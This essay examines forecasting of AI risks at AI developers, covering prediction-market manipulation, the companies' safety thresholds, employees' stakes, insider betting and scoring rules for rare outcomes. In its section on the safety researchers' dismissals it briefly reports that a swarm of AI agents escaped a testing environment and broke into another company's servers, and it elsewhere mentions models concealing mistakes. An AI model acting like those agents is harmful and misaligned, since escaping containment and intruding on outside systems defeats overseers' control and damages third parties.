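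Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders are cautious and learn from prices. When a price jumps from 50% to 55%, someone who believes 50% will bet against it, but only with part of her money. She may also wonder whether the buyer knew something, and raise her own estimate. In a simulated market, eleven traders who never learned from the price undid only about 40% of the jump. When traders took the price as their own belief, they undid none of it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* similarly reports that in its simulations, a rich trader with a mistaken belief distorted prices for longer when the others followed the crowd or were slow to learn.

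The main experiment used play money that traders could give to charity, but a smaller follow-up used a currency they could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 of these markets by four points, at an average cost of about $16. The effect shrank over the next six days but didn't disappear. Prices may have recovered faster than in the main experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure. In markets with recent trading, traders undid 43% of the push with cash and 51% with play money. So there is no sign that cash alone protects a small market.

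Hanson has long argued that manipulators don't make market prices less accurate on average and can even make them more accurate. The writer Matt Yglesias had warned that oil and coal companies would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if it weakened support for clean energy laws. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson replies that people who trade for such reasons lose money to anyone who knows better. The chance to win that money attracts informed traders, who trade more and do more research. He grants that a particular purchase can raise a price, because others can't tell whether the buyer knows something, but he claims that prices are more accurate on average when traders know that somebody may be trying to manipulate them.

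Rasooly and Rozzi's result doesn't contradict this, because they measured the effect of trades that nobody expected, whereas Hanson's argument is about traders who expect manipulation and prepare for it. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, also assume that the other traders don't know exactly which price the manipulator wants. The price they expect the manipulator to want then has no effect, because they allow for it in advance. Their uncertainty about the manipulator's aim can make prices more accurate by raising the profits of informed traders. Hanson says the theory and the laboratory evidence for it are not an absolute guarantee.

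The argument depends on informed traders having enough to gain, and in an office market they may not. Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold is 20% and the engineer pushes the price down to 10% in the automated market described above. A colleague who knows the right number can expect to earn about $4 by moving the price back, which won't pay for an afternoon of reading evaluation reports. If the manager made the stakes fifty times larger, the colleague could expect to earn $222, but the manager could lose up to about $3,500 on a question that started at 50%. Many of the colleagues who know the right number may also want the launch as much as the engineer does.

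Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the blog post, is that traders who resist someone pushing the price for her own reasons will also resist an insider with real evidence, since they can't tell the two apart. If an engineer sells because she has seen a poor test result, colleagues who suspect she is protecting her bonus will move the price partway back, and the manager will lose part of a true warning.

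Laboratory experiments can separate these cases because the researcher knows the truth. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), eight people traded contracts on which of three states was the true one, and four others, acting as managers, saw the prices and voted on a policy. Half the traders could rule out one false state and the other half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. In some rounds, two of the traders would earn a large bonus if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

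Without these manipulators, the highest price indicated the truth in more than 90% of rounds. With them, it did so in 75% of rounds when everyone knew they were present, and in 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were. Nobody new could join the market, and trading lasted two minutes, so informed traders had little chance to arrive and profit, as Hanson expects them to. An office market with forty invited colleagues is also closed to new traders. Choo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Deck, Lin and Porter, in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative.

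The managers' reactions did further damage. Even in rounds without manipulators, they ignored good prices because they suspected there might be some, and they earned 37% less than the right policy could have earned them. When manipulators were present, the managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market.

Trust can also fail because people don't understand what the market is for. In *Improving decisions with market information*, Dianat and Siemroth (2021) ran a laboratory market in which workers knew the state of a project and could reveal it by trading, while a manager had to decide what to do about it. When the researchers gave no guidance, the market design that should have worked better in theory led to worse decisions than a simpler one. The experiment tested whether trades inform decisions, not whether workers would sabotage a project they had bet against.

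When participants were told how the market was supposed to work, the managers made better decisions and the two designs did about equally well.

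## Forecasting at AI developers today

AI developers make decisions that depend on forecasts about their own models, but outsiders can check very few of those forecasts. The companies' safety policies give far more detail about what happens after a model crosses a capability threshold than about how anyone estimates when it will.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI once listed forecasting among its tasks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarizes the purpose of the 2023 framework as tracking, evaluating, forecasting and mitigating catastrophic risks. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), opens by describing an approach to "tracking and preparing for" dangerous capabilities. It sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold,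 and if a model reaches the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI has to start preparing before a model reaches a threshold, so someone has to forecast when that will happen. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. Someone at the company must have judged that the models were close to the threshold, whether or not they made a numerical forecast.

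OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, comes closer to numerical forecasting. It commits OpenAI to estimating the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But the document contains no such estimates, gives no dates for reaching the next risk tier, and mentions no market, scored poll or forecasting panel, though OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes a question about whether OpenAI will treat a model as dangerous more likely to resolve yes than a question about whether the model is dangerous.

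Anthropic wrote a forecast into the definition of its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it by replacing the company's researchers, but Anthropic will also count it as crossed if the company observes *or expects* AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the usual yearly gain were equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, the doubled gain would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81. Applying this test requires forecasting the pace of progress and estimating how fast it would have been without AI's help. Nobody can observe the second number, so estimates of it can't be scored.

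Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The main text of the policy does not call for the experts to give probabilities that are later scored. The company publishes safety goals and promises to grade its progress publicly, but missing an ambitious goal does not show that a company forecast badly if it never said how likely success was.

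The public record is thin, and either company could be running markets or polls that it hasn't announced, as Google did with its general company markets.

European regulators may soon ask AI companies for more forecasting. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a meeting of companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A central proposal would require each company to use structured forecasting to estimate when its future models might exceed the highest risk tier that any of its models had already reached. The European Commission is also considering whether to combine these estimates into an industry-wide forecast, which CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* also reports. Combining them would make it harder to blame a company for a worrying number, but also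 harder to notice that one company always gives a late date, unless the Commission kept the individual estimates and scored them.

When outsiders forecast whether a model will reach one of these thresholds, the company that developed it controls the answer. The creator of the play-money market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* wanted to know whether a model would need Anthropic's third level of protections by the end of 2025. Anthropic then applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 but said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. The market's description required an announcement "without hedging", so the creator leaned toward waiting to resolve it.

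FutureSearch, which publishes AI-related forecasts, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will make a determination about the next level, ASL-4, by May 2027. Its reasoning relies heavily on upcoming risk reports, in which Anthropic will be able to document the safeguards, so the forecast is partly about documentation. Anthropic has also changed its policy often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It no longer bases its recommendations for the industry on these levels. If the manager writes a question around a company threshold, she should copy the definition into the question, because the company may rewrite it before the question closes.

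### How well outsiders have forecast AI progress

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast how AI would change during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the 421 sets of answers with what happened. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. As a group they already believed in fast progress, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

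About half of the survey covered scores on AI tests. In the table below, the starting score includes results from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time the survey opened. The last column gives the median forecaster's expected rise as a share of the actual rise.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
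| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

The forecasters predicted progress in mathematics and research well, but underestimated progress in computer use and hacking. They overestimated progress on software, where some had argued that companies would train their models specifically for the test. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

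The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are too few to judge the forecasters' skill with much confidence. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

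Some forecasters expected OpenAI to underreport dangerous abilities, since a high hacking score, for example, would bring a company more scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this belief helped lower the forecasts for both biology and hacking. The bias turned out to be smaller than these forecasters thought, so adjusting for it made their forecasts worse. The larger mistake on biology was doubting that models could give much help to people with only basic training.

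The forecasters' biggest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap, but even with the correct one, $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the actual share was about 0.6%.

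Experts and superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, held a tournament on long-term risks. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. A good forecaster can be surprised once, but both groups' forecasts for other AI tests were also too low.

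The institute's 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, shows why such errors matter. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but testing suggested that o3 had done it by April 2025. By their own estimates, then, the experts should have put the risk at five times the figure they gave. Nobody has scored either estimate, and one year without an epidemic would provide little evidence about which was more accurate.

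Forecasters have also moved up their dates for later milestones. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reported in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These revisions show that the forecasters now think their old dates were too late, but not that the new dates are right.

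Most of the large errors about capabilities were underestimates, whereas the employees in Google's markets expected projects to finish sooner than they did. The manager's question combines both kinds of forecast, because whether the model crosses the threshold by the end of June depends on how capable it is and on whether the team finishes training and testing it on time. She would learn more by asking about these separately, for instance how likely the model is to pass the test whenever the team runs it, and how likely the team is to run it by 30 June.

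### What an employee has at stake

Outside forecasters lose only a little standing when they are wrong about AI, while staff at an AI developer may own shares worth more than their house. Webull, citing Axios, reports that investors lined up about $6 billion to buy shares from Anthropic's current and former employees at a $350 billion valuation, but the employees chose to sell fewer than the investors wanted. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, $1 million of shares at the first valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the second.

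A stake like this can easily outweigh a payment for accuracy. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of shares and thinks that delaying the launch would cut their value by 2%, or $60,000. If forecasting 100% instead of 0% would raise the chance of a delay by five percentage points, it would cost her $3,000 on average. With an accuracy payment of $100 times the Brier score, she would report 0% under the formula for career bias, whatever she believed. Her shares might also push her toward a higher forecast, since news of a powerful new model can excite investors. As with a launch bonus, averaging her forecast with her colleagues' doesn't help, because most of them own shares too.

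The thresholds affect schedules and budgets. Under OpenAI's framework, a team that expects its model to reach the High threshold is also predicting that the model can't launch until the safeguards are ready. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. At Anthropic, crossing a threshold would mean more money for security research. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

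Employees must also consider what may happen to them if they speak up. The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 1 October that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied the next day.

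ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

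OpenAI wrote that it had investigated thoroughly and found that the researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not say what they had shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule against people who sincerely thought they were doing their jobs. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

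Nobody fired the three over a forecast. But the dismissals could still deter a colleague from giving a worrying probability to an outside reviewer, even if she doesn't know which account of them is right. Suppose she values her job and unvested shares at $1 million and thinks an honest answer has a 1% chance of losing her both. Her expected loss is $10,000, a hundred times the $100 she has at stake on her accuracy. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, but nobody has measured whether the messages had that effect.

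Other staff left by choice. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

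Resignations can change an internal forecast even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Suppose ten of the manager's forty colleagues put the chance of a serious incident at 50% and the other thirty put it at 10%, for an average of 20%. If five of the ten worried colleagues resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 16%. An executive who watched only the average would think the danger had shrunk. The manager could avoid this by tracking the answers of people who took part in both rounds and by asking departing staff for a last forecast.

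Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of it anonymously, to more than one recipient, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who forecasts a 40% chance of crossing a threshold isn't reporting a breach, so the promise of protection from retaliation doesn't clearly cover her.

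### Staff who bet on public markets

Employees who don't share what they know at work can still bet on it elsewhere. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The timing raised suspicions, but it doesn't prove that the traders worked at OpenAI, because rumors about releases often circulate in public.

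OpenAI did find one such case. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that the company had fired someone for using confidential information on outside prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The Wired report, which Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* also quotes, includes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales relied on signs such as account age and bet size, so some of the positions may belong to lucky or well-read outsiders.

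The largest alleged case is at Google. On 27 May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, which carry maximum sentences of 10, 20 and 20 years respectively. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made a profit of about $1.2 million. The bets were on which celebrities would be among Google's most-searched people of the year, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, adds that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets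 in the US, sued him the same day. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

People have lost their jobs over much smaller bets. Kalshi found that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets about the star's videos with "near-perfect" success. Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange fined the editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and that his employer fired him. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations into insider trading in 2025 and said it had passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). More trading and closer monitoring would both raise the number of investigations, so the increase doesn't show that insiders have become more dishonest.

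In 2026, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley added rules on prediction markets to their staff handbooks, and employees who break them can lose their jobs. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) also quotes a lawyer who says that many employers still have no explicit policy. *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026) reports that by November, at least half of the largest US banks, those that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, limited their employees' personal trades on prediction markets. OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, and the ban specifically mentions prediction markets.

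The exchanges are also helping employers enforce such rules. Kalshi announced in the summer that it would ask people who bet on sensitive company matters to name their employer, and block trades based on their answers. In August it announced a partnership that lets companies monitor their employees' bets. Kalshi's compliance chief argued that without such data, a company could only tell its staff not to trade at all.

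If the allegations are true, the Google case is an example of cash leading people to reveal information their employer wanted to keep private. It is weak evidence that cash improves decisions, because the information was about celebrities and Google already had it.

### Why most internal questions can't go on a public market

*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short online post, argues that public prediction markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI companies, by collecting public information and drawing private information out of insiders. It suggests subsidizing the most important markets. It also lists drawbacks, including leaks of dangerous information, thin trading, and the risk of staff behaving differently if they knew outsiders could learn what they were doing.

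If the manager put her question on Polymarket, competitors would learn from the wording alone that the company had a new model in training, which test worried it and when it expected an answer. If well-informed colleagues then traded and the price rose to 80%, competitors and anyone hoping to steal the model would also learn roughly what the company had found. She could keep the finding secret only if the people who knew the answer didn't trade, but then the price would reflect the guesses of people who had never seen the model.

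The law and the exchanges' rules keep many of those people out anyway. Prosecutors accuse Spagnuolo of violating his duties to his employer by using its confidential information. An AI developer might try to let its staff trade, but an exchange could still block them, and the outsiders on the other side of their bets would have good reason to complain. The employees with the most to lose would probably stay away first. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made about $3,300 on average, a poor reward for risking a career and unvested shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The insiders who still traded would tend to be reckless, badly informed about the rules or short of money, and none of these traits makes someone a good judge of risk.

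Public markets remain useful for events that outsiders can see, such as a model's release date or its score on a published test. The Information reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week of December 2025. At that time, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce during 2026 that it had developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person. Even this question depends on what OpenAI announces, which the company controls, rather than on what its AI can do.

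The manager could therefore use public prices as one input, but she would have to ask her own question inside the company. A market or poll that pays in play money or small prizes could keep the answer private. But colleagues who saw the price could still become insiders, as at Google, and the problem grows when a company sells shares to the public. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that Anthropic has been preparing to do so and considering how much stock existing shareholders may sell on the first day and how long they must hold the rest. Once the shares were trading publicly, a colleague who saw an internal price of 80% on a launch delay could profit by selling shares, so the company would have to restrict who sees the forecast or when those people may trade.

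## Rewarding forecasts of risks that resolve late or never

Every accuracy payment described so far needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. If the manager asks whether a model will pass a test by 30 June, she can pay people in July. She would struggle to score forecasts of whether a model her company releases this year will help someone cause an epidemic. The answer may take ten years, and most of her forty colleagues will have left by then. Epidemics of this kind are so rare that several years without one would prove little. If one did happen, investigators might never trace it to the model. A worrying forecast might also persuade the company to add safeguards that prevent the epidemic. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) concludes that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the outcome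 are hard to find.

### Disasters that cancel the payment

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays a forecaster for accuracy at the end of the quarter, she will be paid only if the firm survives. Her best report is therefore 0%, whatever she believes.

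Markets have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a trader thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely and that a dollar would be worth half as much to her afterwards. She will pay at most about 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* raises this problem for markets on AI companies, where traders may see a real chance of extinction or of losing their property, but offers no solution.

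The manager could get around it by paying in advance. A colleague who reports *r* receives *k*(2*r* − *r*²) today and repays 2*kr*, plus interest, if the disaster hasn't happened by the deadline. With *k* at $1,000, someone who reports 10% receives $190 and will probably have to repay $200. A colleague who believes 10% expects to come out $10 ahead by reporting it, and any other report would earn less on average. The rule creates the same incentives as the Brier score, but the colleague gets the money while there is still time to spend it. Most honest forecasters would repay slightly more than they received, so the manager would have to add a flat fee to persuade anyone to take part.

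### Risks of one in a hundred

Suppose the security specialist believes that a launch has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, but reports 0.1%. The table shows how much this costs her on average if the manager deducts $100 times the Brier score, or pays $100 times the logarithmic score. It also shows the average cost of two other errors.

| Belief | Report | Cost under the Brier score | Cost under the logarithmic score |
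|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | $1.00 | $2.04 |
| 1% | 1.9% | $0.008 | $0.26 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.008 | $1.41 |

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the Brier score penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. This makes very low forecasts too attractive for rare events. If the true chance is 1%, always forecasting 0% earns a better Brier score on average than always forecasting 2.1%. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore warns against using it to evaluate forecasts of extreme events. The logarithmic score penalizes understating a 1% chance as 0.1% about two-thirds as heavily as a ten-point error near 50%, while the Brier score penalizes it less than a hundredth as heavily. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found that conclusions about forecasters of world events varied greatly with the scoring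 rule, so the manager should choose her rule before anyone forecasts.

But no scoring rule can make up for missing data. Suppose one colleague always puts the chance of an incident at 1%, another always puts it at 0.1%, and the first is right. There is a 37% chance that a hundred launches will pass without an incident, in which case the second colleague will have the better score. After 300 comparable launches, which would take 25 years at one a month, the manager would have an 80% chance of having seen at least two incidents. That would be good evidence against the 0.1% forecast, which, if right, would lead to two or more incidents only 4% of the time. Showing that the first colleague had a better average Brier score, by the formula from the football season, would take about 3,800 launches.

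The choice of scoring rule matters even with 500 launches. If the true chance is 1%, the logarithmic score ranks the colleague who is right first 96% of the time and the Brier score does so 88% of the time. If the true chance is 0.1%, the figures are 91% for the logarithmic score and 99% for the Brier score. The logarithmic score is therefore better at identifying forecasters who understate the risk, but worse at identifying those who overstate it.

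Earthquake researchers face rarer events but have far more cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) calculates how often several scores could tell two forecasts apart, given 2,000 to 20,000 cases and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event in each. It recommends doing this check before looking at the results. The manager could do the same before offering a bonus. If she can't expect enough launches to tell an honest forecaster from a dishonest one, the bonus will mostly reward luck.

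### Paying people to match each other

Some outcomes are unknown only because investigating them is expensive. Suppose the manager wants to know in which of forty past projects a model concealed a mistake, and each investigation costs $5,000. She can collect probabilities on all forty, investigate four at random, and pay ten times the usual rate on those. Lehmann notes that under a proper scoring rule, honesty is still the forecaster's best strategy when there is only some chance that anyone will check.

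If no investigation could settle the question, the payment has to depend on what other people report. The simplest method pays two people when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes a pictured animal as an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. The method therefore collects common knowledge and misses what only one colleague knows, which is what the manager most wants to hear.

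Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, corrects for this by working out what each person's evidence implies about other people's answers. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and several reviewers examine it separately. Each has an 80% chance of finding a warning sign if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is not. A reviewer who finds one should think there is a 57% chance that any given other reviewer found one too. A reviewer who finds nothing should put that chance at 14%.

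The organizer asks each reviewer only whether she found a warning sign. The organizer converts a yes into a 57% forecast that another reviewer will report one, and a no into a 14% forecast. The organizer then scores the forecast against the other reviewer's answer and pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. If the others are honest, a reviewer who found a sign expects $75 for reporting it and $57 for hiding it.

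A reviewer earns more by being honest only if the others are honest too. If all the reviewers say they found nothing, each earns $98, while a group of honest reviewers earns $85 on average. If only one reviewer reported a real warning sign, that reviewer would get $68. Reviewers who all want the launch wouldn't need to agree on a lie beforehand, since each would expect the others to keep quiet. The organizer also has to know the 20%, 80% and 10% in advance, and nobody knows those figures for a new kind of model.

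When Gao and colleagues tested a simple version of peer prediction on paid online workers in 2014, the workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. A control group on fixed pay was more honest. The test made cheating easy because people played many rounds, and it favored fixed pay because telling the truth took no effort. The result is still a bad sign for an office, where people deal with each other for years.

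### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organizer to know those percentages. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of the manager's colleagues say that a serious incident will happen and the typical prediction was 15%, "yes" earns the logarithm of 0.30/0.15, or 0.69, and "no" earns the logarithm of 0.70/0.85, or −0.19. People also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

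This rewards honesty if people treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Someone who expects an incident will give a higher estimate of how many people share that view than her skeptical colleagues will, so she expects it to be surprisingly common. The argument assumes that everyone started with the same opinion and then saw one piece of evidence each, and that everyone else is honest. Groups can collude here too and earn at least as much as they would by being honest.

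Most of the experiments that seem to support the truth serum did not really test it. The researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the scoring, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. This announcement works fairly well. Weaver and Prelec (2013) paid people for every name they claimed to recognize, including invented ones, and the announcement almost removed the exaggeration this encouraged. In another of their experiments, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical and 47% when they believed that honesty paid. People who actually had to donate gave 44%. In one experiment without the announcement, people saw only their scores and still claimed fewer invented names over time, which is better evidence for the scoring itself.

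The manager could make the same announcement, but it would be true only if the others were honest, and engineers with a launch bonus would have good reason to check whether it was. The method also needs answers in categories, so she would have to offer ranges such as "under 1%" and "1% to 5%". The scores can be strange. In a study of energy prices, experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% would have received high scores, while those who predicted the range in between, 26–50%, would have received a negative score.

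Peer betting is a simpler related method in which people bet on how many others will give a particular answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained the payments fully to their participants, which few other researchers have done. Participants did more unpaid work to gather evidence under peer betting than on fixed pay, but less than when they bet on the truth. In a second study, peer betting raised the number of people who admitted breaking infectious-disease safety rules by 10%. This result is encouraging for a company that wants staff to report embarrassing facts, but the respondents had little to lose by answering.

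Most methods of this kind assume that people care about the payment and not about what the organizer does with their answers, but the manager's engineer cares a great deal about that. The model behind peer betting allows for such motives. In that model, larger rewards make people more truthful, so the manager would have to offer more than the launch bonus. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods, found that none can fully prevent collusion, and does not yet recommend any of them for business or policy.

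### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and splitting them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the organizer pays her according to how close she comes. If she expects the other team to be careful and accurate, her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth.

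Forecasters could also all win by giving the same lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could win by all saying zero, all copying a figure from a quick web search, or all doing serious research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number, only that number can win.

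Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 deaths, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. A second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the two rewarded groups were almost tied, and the typical person in either one beat the typical person in the third group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave around their forecasts, the group judged on real outcomes did slightly better than the group judged against the panel.

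This is the best experimental result for any of these methods, but the panel made the task easier. Participants were predicting proven forecasters whom the researchers scored on real outcomes, so they had good reason to expect the panel to be honest and accurate. Lehmann points out that two equal groups predicting each other might behave differently. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of COVID-19 deaths under 13 policy options. The teams broadly agreed, but there was no true answer to compare their estimates with.

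A related method scores each person against the crowd's combined forecast. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found it competitive with scoring on outcomes when there were few questions. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment on unlikely events in which it improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, found that AI forecasters' scores against the other models' combined forecast correlated strongly with their Brier scores, but only when the researchers averaged the forecasts in a suitable way and then extremized the result. Simple means and medians sometimes did poorly. Lehmann cautions that tests on existing forecasts can't show how people would behave once the consensus determined their pay.

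Information that only one person has is a harder problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. With twenty people, the most the manager could put on each team, the chance is 12%. If the fact is a test result that only one engineer has seen, the other team will almost certainly miss it.

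Suppose this engineer now puts the probability at 40% but expects the other team to say 10%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and report a weighted average of their own estimate and the forecast they expect from others. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will say 17.5%, and if it matters nine times as much, she will say 13%. As with Prendergast's bonus for matching the boss, a larger prize makes her forecast less honest.

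The method would fail among like-minded staff even if nobody tried to game it. If both teams have heard the research director say 10%, each has an obvious number to match. Karger and colleagues also worry about friends on opposite teams, and recommend keeping team membership anonymous. The manager would do better to have her colleagues predict the forecasts of a panel of outsiders who have seen the test results and have no stake in the launch.

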